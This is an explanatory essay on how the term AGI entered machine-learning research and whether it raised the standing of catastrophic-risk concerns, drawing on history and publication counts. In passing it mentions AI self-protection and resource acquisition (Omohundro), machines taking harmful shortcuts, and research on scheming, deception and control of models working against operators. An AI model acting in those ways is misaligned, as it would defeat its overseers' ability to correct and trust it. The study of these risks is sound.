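# How talk of artificial general intelligence spreads through machine-learning research, and what it does to the standing of catastrophic-risk concerns

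## What AGI means and how the term reached machine learning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. A chess program does one job, and so does a program that reads X-rays. An AGI could do both, and most other mental work that people do, and could learn new kinds of work without a redesign. The term has no single agreed definition, so two people who use it can mean quite different things.

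About 40 researchers came to the first workshop that promoters of the term AGI held, in 2006. Twenty years later, the leading AI companies use the term for what they are trying to build. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that AGI might have arrived or be close. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) presents that claim alongside other researchers' doubts.

Some researchers also think that AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. These are catastrophic risks, and existential risk is their extreme, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment. (AI safety research, the study of how to prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems, is a wider field, and only part of it concerns catastrophe.) Arguments for taking catastrophic risk seriously usually begin with machines at least as capable as people, so as AGI became an ordinary word in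 research, catastrophic risk could have become an ordinary research topic too. But the word also had a reputation for hype, which may have damaged the standing of these concerns. They have legitimacy if a researcher can work and publish on catastrophic risk without losing standing among colleagues. AGI talk, meaning any use of the term or a close equivalent in research, may have increased that legitimacy, reduced it or made no difference.

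### Where machine-learning researchers publish

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs improve by finding patterns in data instead of following rules written by people. It has dominated AI since about 2012. Unlike most scientists, its researchers publish mainly at annual conferences rather than in journals. The most prestigious general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, covers all of AI, including older traditions such as logic and planning. Whether a doctoral student gets a job can depend on a few papers at these conferences.

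Papers reach the main programme through peer review. Several anonymous reviewers read and score each submission, then more senior researchers make the decisions and reject most of them. Reviewers mostly want a proof or an experiment, so a paper that announces a grand aim but reports no measurable result is unlikely to be accepted, whatever the reviewers think of the aim.

Many papers appear first as preprints on arXiv, a free online archive that opened in 1991. Moderators check that each preprint is on topic and looks like research, but nobody there reviews it for correctness. A word can therefore become common on arXiv before any conference has accepted a paper that uses it.

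Workshops are more selective than the archive but less selective than the main programme. A workshop is a small themed meeting, usually lasting a day, held alongside a large conference. Its organisers propose a theme, and a conference committee chooses among the proposals. The organisers then select papers and speakers, with lighter review than in the main programme. A workshop on a topic shows that a committee thought it worth a day's discussion, which is a much weaker sign of acceptance than a paper in the main proceedings. Workshops have long covered ambitious subjects. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, a letter on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the writer recalls helping to organise a NeurIPS workshop on building human-level AI nearly 17 years earlier.

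### Strong AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

"Strong AI" has two meanings. In philosophy, it is John Searle's name for the thesis that a computer running the right program really has a mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, supporters of weak AI accept that machines do or could act intelligently, but need not credit them with minds. Outside philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what others now call AGI. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), argued against Kurzweil's usage because it conflicted with Searle's and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built a chess program as strong as Deep Blue. AGI describes what a machine can do, so someone can expect it soon and still think it will have no inner life.

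"Human-level AI" refers to how capable a system is, and AGI to how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the two are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, could barely form a sentence but were, in Agüera y Arcas's view, already general. Most people combine the two ideas, as does the definition at the head of this section, which requires a wide range of abilities at a human standard. Some early AGI researchers did not accept that standard. Wang and Goertzel, in their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection of theoretical papers, describe one chapter that recommends working up through levels of nonhuman intelligence, with the octopus as an example, and another that sets out a mathematical ideal of rational behaviour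 which no human approaches. Survey researchers use a variant, "high-level machine intelligence", for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help.

Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond the human level. The people who promoted the term AGI expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, since they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Ben Goertzel, the most active of them, calls that level "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or consciousness. This makes evidence on attitudes to risk harder to interpret, because a researcher who calls AGI dangerous and a colleague who calls the danger absurd may have different machines in mind.

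### Why researchers stopped naming the goal

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build machines with general intelligence and expected to succeed soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would take about a generation to solve.

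Simon and Allen Newell had already built a candidate, the General Problem Solver. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller goals until each was simple enough for a rule of thumb. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), credit it with solving puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs between pegs. They say these were not general problems, because the program never learned anything. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build machines that could hold a casual conversation, but it also fell short.

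In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had failed to meet its grand objectives. Support in Britain then collapsed, and the American military's research agency cut its spending at about the same time. A second slump followed in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers disappeared. Historians of the field call these periods AI winters. They made it harder for researchers to make large promises, but the number of researchers did not necessarily fall when funding did. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by the middle of 1978.

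Wang and Goertzel write that the mainstream "became wary of overly ambitious research" and turned to particular problems such as recognising speech or proving theorems. They also report the argument for this turn, which many researchers would still make, that it replaced intuition with theorems and hard experiments, and toy examples with real applications. If a general system is a bundle of good special-purpose systems, researchers working on particular problems are building it one part at a time. Pennachin and Goertzel disagreed, because they thought the best way to build one aspect of a mind by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole mind. On their view, decades of separate successes might bring the general machine little closer.

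Researchers also had social reasons to avoid the subject. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that work on AGI had acquired "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were like designing a perpetual motion machine. They answered that nothing known to science forbids AGI, whereas physics does forbid perpetual motion. Goertzel later told Musser that in the 1990s people considered anyone who even talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase".

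This testimony comes almost entirely from people inside the AGI camp, who had some reason to remember the mainstream as closed. The roboticist Brooks (2018) says instead that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years. The two accounts are compatible if researchers kept the ambition but left it out of their papers and grant proposals. Goertzel came to believe this, though only after the new name had given people a reason to talk.

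### A warning about war, then a book title

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about military catastrophe by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the prospect of machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule. The AI evaluation group METR dates the paper to November of that year.

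Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". It would acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and do practically any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. The definition did not require consciousness, only the ability to do work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

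Gubrud argued that people set the pace of the arms race in the Cold War, and that people tire, make mistakes, go home to rest, and resist being herded into senseless wars. Once machines replace them, production and fighting can proceed without delay or refusal. A fully automated production system can also, in principle, copy itself, so an arsenal could grow by doubling, and a country that started late would fall further behind with every doubling. Each side would then have reason to build first and perhaps to strike first, even if neither wanted a war. Gubrud also mentioned recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could help design better AI systems in a repeating loop, and the argument that machines would eventually escape human control, but found the prospect of a superior technology divided into warring camps more frightening still.

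The phrase first appeared in a discussion of catastrophic risk, but the researchers who made it common got it from somewhere else and wanted it for another purpose. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the same words, and the two met in 2009 at the second AGI conference. (Goertzel's 2011 post misdates that conference to 2010.)

Around 2002, Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build broadly capable AI. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel recalled that the working title, "Real AI", was too provocative because narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked sparkle but used it because he had nothing better. Part of its appeal was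 that it echoed the *g* factor, which psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others.

These accounts come from memory, and credit for the name is not entirely clear. Goertzel has acknowledged elsewhere that Legg and Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, may each think of the name as their own. The date is firmer, because *Essentials of General Intelligence* (Voss, 2002), dated 22 August 2002, uses both the phrase and the abbreviation. It gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which combines the old name and the new one. Voss described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". By that description an AGI could start out knowing very little, whereas Gubrud had described a system that could replace a mine manager or a pilot.

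The book took four more years to appear. Goertzel's post dates it to 2005, but Springer's record of *Artificial General Intelligence* gives 30 November 2006 for the hardcover and 17 January 2007 for the electronic edition. Scholars usually cite it as a 2007 book because that is its copyright date. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* accordingly says Goertzel popularised the term in 2007, five years after the contributors began using it. In the opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that a roughly human-like general intelligence should solve problems without restriction to one domain, be especially efficient in some domains, combine its general and special abilities, learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and get better at new types of problem with experience. They admitted that none of the approaches in the book had yet worked.

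### A workshop, a conference and a society

Goertzel has said openly that he wanted to build a community to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, proposed raising the subject's profile first and looking for investors afterwards. The two organised a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and Klein personally paid most of the cost of the venue and food.

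The first Artificial General Intelligence workshop took place on 20 and 21 May 2006, according to KurzweilAI's *PowerPoints for First Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006), a news item from June 2006. The bibliographic record of the proceedings gives the same dates and lists the location as Washington, of which Bethesda is a suburb. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026, puts attendance at around 40. The speakers included researchers from IBM, Temple University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop showed how many AI researchers had been "secretly harboring AGI interests" and keeping quiet because of "the reputation risk".

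The workshop closed with two panel discussions, one about bottlenecks and how soon AGI might come, and the other titled "How Do We More Greatly Ensure Responsible AGI?" The editors printed a record of the second in the proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). The community therefore discussed risk from its first meeting. In the same volume, however, Pei Wang and Goertzel treated danger as one more doubt to dispel. They answered a list of common objections to their research, which included "AGI is dangerous" along with "AGI is impossible" and "AGI is nothing but hype".

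Goertzel announced in the preface that the "AGI Winter" was thawing. Wang dates a return of interest in general-purpose systems, both inside and outside mainstream AI, to roughly 2004 to 2007. Goertzel (2007), writing early that year, noted several recent workshops on "human level intelligence" at mainstream conferences, though he disliked that term. So some mainstream researchers were willing to discuss the goal under an older name before they would use "AGI". Counting only uses of "AGI" would miss their interest.

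The first full conference on AGI met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*, edited by Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008), collects its papers. The conference has met every year since. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed in 2009, and in 2011 the organisers registered the AGI Society, a nonprofit that runs the conference and publishes the journal. According to Wang, AGI researchers set up these separate institutions because mainstream AI did not widely accept the view that intelligence should be studied as a whole.

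They were never completely separate, however. AAAI, the mainstream association, sponsored the first four conferences, and Google hosted the 2011 meeting at its headquarters. Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, leading figures in machine learning, gave keynote talks in 2010 and 2014. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that such invitations were deliberate, because people who would never submit a paper to an AGI conference may still agree to speak at one. Goertzel thought the conferences conferred legitimacy and made it possible to publish an AGI paper in *AI Magazine*, AAAI's own periodical, with co-authors from IBM, but conceded that nobody can tell how the field would have developed without these efforts. Publishing in the journal did less for researchers' careers, because as of 2013 the main citation index did not include it and many universities gave no credit for papers outside that index.

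Researchers concerned with risk also used these venues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, contributed a chapter on the design of minds to the first AGI book. The proceedings of the 2008 AGI conference, AGI-08, included Ronald Arkin's paper on governing lethal behaviour in autonomous robots and Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives". "The Basic AI Drives" argues that sufficiently advanced systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevent it, and it became a standard reference in later work on catastrophic risk. The conference programme also lists Omohundro on the closing panel about future directions. In 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk, helped sponsor the AGI conference in Oxford. For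 some years the AGI conference was one of the few technical meetings where a paper about machines resisting their owners could find an audience. But the conference had low standing in machine learning, so a paper accepted there did little to make the topic respectable at NeurIPS.

### DeepMind and OpenAI take up the goal

The term reached machine learning proper through companies. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They aimed to "solve intelligence", by which they meant general intelligence. Google bought the company in 2014.

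DeepMind's researchers presented results that reviewers already knew how to judge and could admire without approving of the aim of building AGI. Their first well-known paper, on playing Atari video games, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2013. They trained the same design of neural network on seven games, without adjusting it for any particular game, and compared its scores with those of earlier programs and a human player. According to Wang, as deep learning (machine learning with large, many-layered neural networks) continued to succeed, several large companies began to label their results as steps towards AGI. By then the public had watched a DeepMind program beat a champion at Go, and the label sounded less foolish.

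OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in December 2015, was more open about the word. An undated version of OpenAI's *Mission* page, from when the organization had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, gives the mission as building safe AGI and spreading its benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that revised the mission to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), a news report of 10 April, treated the Charter as a change of purpose for an organization whose original task had been to find out how AI could best serve people.

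OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Voss had defined it by the ability to learn anything, so a slow learner with no marketable skills could meet his definition but not OpenAI's. An investor or an economist can use OpenAI's version. It also ties AGI more closely to catastrophic risk, since a system that acts on its own and outperforms people at most work could do great harm through mistakes or misuse.

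OpenAI included "safe" in its statement of the goal, joining two ideas that the early AGI community had mostly kept apart. A researcher in Memphis in 2008 could want AGI and regard safety as a topic for someone else's panel discussion. Both ideas later gained acceptance, but companies announced the goal while their systems were also improving fast, so the dates alone cannot show whether the pairing or the progress persuaded people.

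### Four things that people confuse

A researcher can mention AGI, adopt it as a goal, believe that it is achievable, or take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Writers on both sides of the debate often infer one of these from another, but none of these inferences is reliable.

A researcher can mention AGI, hope to build it, expect it to be built, or warn of a catastrophe without doing the other three. For example, a paper on a program that predicts the shapes of proteins might call the program a small step towards AGI only because its authors want a grand opening sentence. Another author might do the same work in the hope of building a general problem solver, but doubt that anyone will succeed and keep the hope out of print. A third, with no interest in building such a machine, might write "2050" on a questionnaire that asks when one will exist. A fourth, with no opinion about AGI, might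 warn that the program could help someone design a germ that kills millions.

People who discuss AGI usually hold a mix of views about it. Gubrud used the term, thought AGI could exist within a few decades, and feared a catastrophe, but had no wish to build it. Wang has worked for many years on building AGI and regards some widespread fears of it as misconceptions about its nature. Wang grants that crucial safety problems remain open, but concludes that AGI research should speed up in order to solve them. A count of papers containing the term "AGI" would group Gubrud and Wang together, and a forecasting survey would find that both expect success. Only a direct question about danger would distinguish them, and its wording would matter because Wang does not dismiss safety as a subject.

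### Four explanations of how AGI talk could affect the standing of risk

When Muehlhauser interviewed Goertzel in 2013, Muehlhauser was trying to build a field of AI risk research, as Goertzel had done for AGI. Muehlhauser led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe and called this work "Friendly AI". Goertzel thought the name would never catch on among researchers. He advised holding a conference that avoided it, with a wide range of views and a few famous people willing to lend their reputations. He thought AGI had grown quickly because many researchers already wanted to work on it but were ashamed to admit it. He was unsure whether Friendly AI had similar hidden support, and thought the field would be harder to build without it.

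The conversation includes rough versions of most of the ways in which the standing of AGI and the standing of catastrophic-risk concerns could be connected. Four explanations are worth comparing with the evidence.

- AGI talk makes catastrophic risk thinkable (premise). A researcher who regards human-level machines as fantasy has no reason to ask what they might do to us. Once colleagues discuss AGI as a real prospect, the question of danger follows, and a paper about it no longer has to begin by defending its subject.

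- The association with hype and science fiction discredits risk (taint). On this account AGI sounds like marketing or a film plot to many researchers, and a warning that depends on it sounds the same. More AGI talk would then make it harder for a careful paper on catastrophe to get a fair reading.

- Risk research gained entry by avoiding the term (separation). Researchers recast their worries as problems in present-day systems, such as a program that finds a loophole in its instructions, and reviewers accepted the results as ordinary machine learning. The standing of AGI would then have made little difference, because the successful papers did not lean on it.

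- Progress in AI raised both (common cause). As systems became more capable, general intelligence looked less remote and the possible harm looked larger. AGI talk and concern about risk would rise together even if neither had any effect on the other.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Taint would give researchers a motive for separation, and the premise explanation could hold for a student choosing a thesis topic while taint held for the professor reviewing the resulting paper. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If AGI talk supplied the premise, risk concerns should get attention first among the people and at the meetings that accepted AGI first. If taint is the explanation, the same argument should fare worse with the word "AGI" attached than without it. If separation is the explanation, safety papers in the main proceedings should seldom mention AGI. The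 common-cause explanation is the hardest to rule out, because a graph that shows both AGI talk and risk concerns rising after a famous new model fits it and the premise explanation equally well. Telling the explanations apart takes evidence about individual researchers, or an experiment that changes only the wording.

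## Publication counts: how often papers mention AGI and AI safety

Many people who follow AI research have the impression that the term AGI is spreading. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the term appears more and more often in press releases, interviews and computer science papers, but gives no count. Bibliometrics, the study of a field by counting its publications, words, authors and citations, can quantify such impressions. Counts can show which topics researchers publish on, where, and in what vocabulary, though not what they privately believe. The premise and separation explanations predict different results for all three.

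### How to count mentions of a term

Counting mentions of AGI requires first choosing a corpus, the set of papers to search. The usual choices are arXiv, a general database such as Scopus, or the proceedings of particular conferences. New vocabulary appears earliest on arXiv, while proceedings contain only what reviewers accepted. Scopus covers journals and proceedings in every academic subject, so a rise in mentions there might come mostly from medicine or education rather than machine learning.

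An unsuitable corpus can leave out most of the field. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, which covers 1991 to May 2020, draws on 464,373 journal articles but excludes conference papers, where much machine-learning research is published. MIT Technology Review downloaded all 16,625 abstracts in arXiv's "artificial intelligence" section up to 18 November 2018 and tracked the words in them. It found that neural networks became popular in the early 2010s, but arXiv files many machine-learning papers in other sections.

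The researcher must next choose the search terms. A search for "AGI" alone would miss papers that use "human-level AI" instead. A longer list of terms finds more papers, but more of them are irrelevant. The researcher must also decide which parts of each paper to search. Titles and abstracts are short, so a term that appears there is probably important to the paper. A full-text search also finds passing remarks in introductions and the titles of books in the reference list.

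The researcher then divides the number of hits by the number of all papers in the corpus that year. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", did this for six databases and ran every search on the same day, because databases keep adding papers. Finally, someone should read a sample of the hits to see how many are relevant.

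An invented example shows how much the last two steps matter. Suppose that 50 of 50,000 papers mention AGI in one year, and 600 of 120,000 do some years later. The number of papers mentioning AGI has grown 12-fold, but because the field has also grown, their share has risen only fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%. Now suppose that reviewers checking by hand find 90% of the early hits relevant but only 70% of the later ones. That leaves 45 relevant papers in the first year and 420 in the second, or 0.09% and 0.35% of all papers. The share has then grown about 3.9-fold, roughly a third of the 12-fold growth in the raw count.

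The number of papers that mention a term can rise simply because more papers are published. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014, when one of the five did not meet, and 12,026 in 2024. A term that appeared in the same share of papers in both years would therefore have appeared in about ten times as many papers in 2024. Something similar happened in the press. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news articles about AI from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AGI came up in 15 articles before the release and 100 after it, but the share was about 1.9% in both periods. The count rose because there were far more articles about AI.

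Checking the search hits by hand reveals false positives but not the papers the search missed. Few studies estimate how many were missed, which requires reading a sample of the papers without hits and is tedious when only around one paper in a thousand is relevant.

### What a search for "AGI" finds by mistake

A search for a short abbreviation can return unrelated papers. "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income in American tax law, and a search that ignores capital letters will find AgI, the chemical formula for silver iodide. *Oil & Water?* (2024), a study of how AI has spread through the sciences, left "ML" out of its search terms because "ml" also means millilitre. Such false matches matter more in a general database than in papers from a machine-learning conference.

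Within machine learning, the names of benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) are a bigger problem. ARC-AGI, for example, is a collection of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. A paper that reports a score on ARC-AGI contains the letters "AGI" even if it uses the benchmark only as a hard test and isn't concerned with general intelligence. As a benchmark becomes popular, these false hits multiply, so the share of hits that are relevant can fall, as it did in the invented example. An uncorrected count would then overstate the growth of AGI talk.

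Some papers mention AGI in order to reject it, such as *Position: Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025), published at ICML. This paper belongs in any count of how common the subject has become, but it shouldn't be counted as support for the goal. A rise in mentions could come from growing enthusiasm, growing irritation, or an argument between the two, and a search engine cannot distinguish them. A person or a language model has to read the papers and sort the mentions into those that endorse AGI, reject it, or merely use the word.

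### Counts of papers about AGI

No one has published a good count of AGI mentions at the leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The existing studies cover other venues or end before ChatGPT's release.

The largest recent search covered all academic subjects. *Forecasting Artificial General Intelligence for Sustainable Development Goals* (Raman, Iyer and Nedungadi, 2025) searched Dimensions, a publication database that covers more journals than Scopus, on 15 January 2025. It found 2,545 papers from 2015 onwards with "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI", "human level AI", "human-like AI" or one of several phrases about superintelligence in the title or abstract. This is a total for the whole period, not adjusted for the size of the database, so it doesn't show the rate of growth. The search terms also cover different topics. "Strong AI" finds philosophy papers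 on whether machines have minds, and "human-like AI" could find a study of whether customers prefer a friendly chatbot.

Raman and his co-authors studied how AGI research relates to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health and clean energy. They used a machine-learning filter to keep only papers connected with those goals, which left 354. Removing preprints, editorials and papers in languages other than English left 199, and two experts read the titles and abstracts and reduced the set to 191. In this set AGI research seems to spread from computing into medicine, education, energy and law, but the filter selected for subjects like health and education and left out the other 2,354 papers, so the set can't show how far AGI research as a whole has spread. Raman and his co-authors call the work "loosely associated" with AGI and acknowledge that much of it may concern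 increasingly adaptable narrow AI.

A related study, *Navigating artificial general intelligence development* (2025), used software to group AGI papers by shared words and found five themes: integration into society, technical progress, explainability, ethics and cognition, and brain-inspired systems. Catastrophic risk was not among them. Some papers on it may fall under the ethics or society themes, but they did not form a group large or distinctive enough to be a separate theme.

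Kumpulainen and Terziyan (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence vs. Industry 4.0*, came closest to measuring how mainstream AI treated the subject. They searched papers published from 2015 to 2019 in the AGI community's own conference and journal, two respected general AI journals, and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Their search terms were "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "human-level AI", "HLAI" and "superintelligence". Of the 92 relevant papers they found, about 86% came from the AGI conference, 6.5% from the AGI journal, and only seven papers from the three general venues. IJCAI published 3,923 papers in those years, and only four of them, roughly one in a thousand, were about AGI.

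DeepMind and OpenAI were openly pursuing general intelligence by then, but the IJCAI proceedings barely reflected this. Output in the five venues was also small and unsteady, averaging 18.4 papers a year, with a peak of 25 in 2018 and a fall to 13 in 2019. The figures support Wang's account that the AGI community needed separate institutions because the mainstream had little room for it. They exclude IJCAI papers that mentioned AGI only in passing, since Kumpulainen and Terziyan kept only papers about the topic.

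Eleven of the same 92 papers (12%) dealt with AI safety, and these appeared at a fairly regular rate even in years when papers on other topics became scarce. They covered how to give a machine the right values, how to contain a superintelligent system, and how to stop a machine from reaching its goal by a harmful shortcut. The premise explanation predicts that risk concerns will get attention first among people who already accept AGI, and here they did. But accepting AGI may have led members of the community to worry about risk, or people who were already worried may have joined because they could find an audience at few other technical meetings.

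Kumpulainen and Terziyan also collected hit counts from Google Scholar, a search engine that looks through the full text of many papers. Searches for "artificial general intelligence", "strong AI" or "superintelligence" returned 1,160 hits for 2015 and 4,850 for 2020, a fourfold rise. It would be easy to quote this as the growth of AGI talk before ChatGPT. (They used the numbers for something else, to compare how closely AGI and machine learning were each connected with automated manufacturing.)

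Other numbers in the same table give reason for caution. Hits for "machine learning" or "deep learning" fell slightly between 2015 and 2020, from 17,100 to 16,400, although machine learning was booming. For 2020, the search for papers that mentioned both machine learning and automated manufacturing returned 17,700 hits, more than the search for machine learning alone. A true count could not do this, since every paper that mentions both subjects also mentions the first. Google Scholar's hit counts are estimates, and these were evidently poor. Hits for the broadest search, for anything that mentioned artificial intelligence, industry or manufacturing, fell from 1.63 million to 366,000. As a share of those hits, the fourfold rise would become nearly 19-fold. AGI talk probably did grow in those years, but the size of the growth is unknown.

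Counts also depend heavily on what is searched. The Google Scholar hits for 2015 to 2020 total 16,200. Raman and his co-authors used a longer list of terms and covered about four more years, but found only 2,545 papers, because they searched only titles and abstracts and used a different database. Totals can therefore differ sixfold without either being wrong.

Someone could now do the missing count for the main conferences fairly cheaply. The proceedings are free online, and a language model could read every paper that contains one of the terms and record whether its authors endorse, reject or merely mention AGI. Researchers have already used language models this way to count safety papers.

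### The share of AI papers on safety

The evidence on safety is much better. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted for the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The conferences were NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

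| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold, but their share of all papers grew only about 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Over the same period, the share of papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7%. In 2025 safety overtook ethics for the first time, with 1,282 papers against 1,213. The rise of safety was therefore not part of a general rise in the share of papers about harm. It took place within the mainstream, since 97% of the safety papers appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences.

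Silva and Oduro used a language model instead of a keyword search because words such as "alignment" have several meanings. In image processing, alignment means lining up two pictures. They first used the model to sort every paper into one of four classes (safety, ethics, reliability and everything else), with instructions to keep doubtful cases. This produced 3,172 possible safety papers. They then ran the model on these papers again, with longer instructions, to determine whether safety was a main aim or just a side note, which left 2,182.

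To test the results, Silva and Oduro gave samples to a second model from a different developer. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage and 85% of the time at the second. Most papers pass the second stage, so the models would often agree there by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46 at that stage. One of the authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have been missed. Still, the larger first-stage set shows the same steep rise, so errors at the second stage are unlikely to have created the trend.

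The definition of safety is a more serious problem. Silva and Oduro counted research on understanding, aligning or securing "highly capable" systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Under their rules, a paper on fooling an image classifier counts as reliability research, but a paper on fooling a large language model counts as safety research. Many researchers moved from image classifiers to language models between 2020 and 2025, so someone who studied attacks on AI systems throughout could have gone from publishing reliability papers to publishing safety papers without changing interests. Some of the 13-fold rise must come from this, though the published totals do not show how much.

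Other groups define AI safety differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, analysed 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to find out whether safety researchers and ethics researchers write papers together. Their safety class is much larger because it includes robustness and explainability, which Silva and Oduro put under reliability. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University research project that tracks publications, had to write its own definition because, as *How we define AI safety tools* explains, the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the main archives and no accepted standard for what belongs in it.

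The Observatory's best-known figure is that safety makes up 2% of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported it in 2024, and people still quote it. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* likewise describes safety as a very small share of the work in both the United States and China. Silva and Oduro's papers make up 3.1% of their corpus over all six years, but this isn't directly comparable with the 2%. The Observatory's corpus includes AI articles of all kinds, many from journals and minor conferences. Its definition of safety must also be much broader, because Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page credits Carnegie Mellon University alone with 646 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, while Silva and Oduro found 2,182 worldwide in a similar period. The 2% also predates most of the growth at the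 leading conferences, so it is a poor guide to 2026.

The number of AI safety papers began growing around 2015 or 2016, several years before most researchers had used a chatbot capable enough to cause concern. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in safety research from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a systematic review of the safety literature, found publications increasing year by year from 2016. Both describe numbers of papers, so part of the rise reflects the growth of AI research as a whole.

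### How many safety papers concern catastrophe

The rise from 0.5% to 6.4% may overstate any gain in the standing of catastrophic-risk concerns. Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422); and alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend (398). A company that wants a polite and reliable chatbot has reason to fund all three, whether or not anyone there fears a catastrophe.

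Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) fell under the topics most closely tied to catastrophe. Fourteen concerned scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 tested for dangerous capabilities, two concerned control (preventing harm by a model that may be working against its operators) and one concerned biological weapons. Together they make up about one in 2,500 of all accepted papers. Silva and Oduro, who had described the safety movement as organised around catastrophe, called the result surprising. Their purpose was to show that the field neglects racism, and they found that eight safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities.

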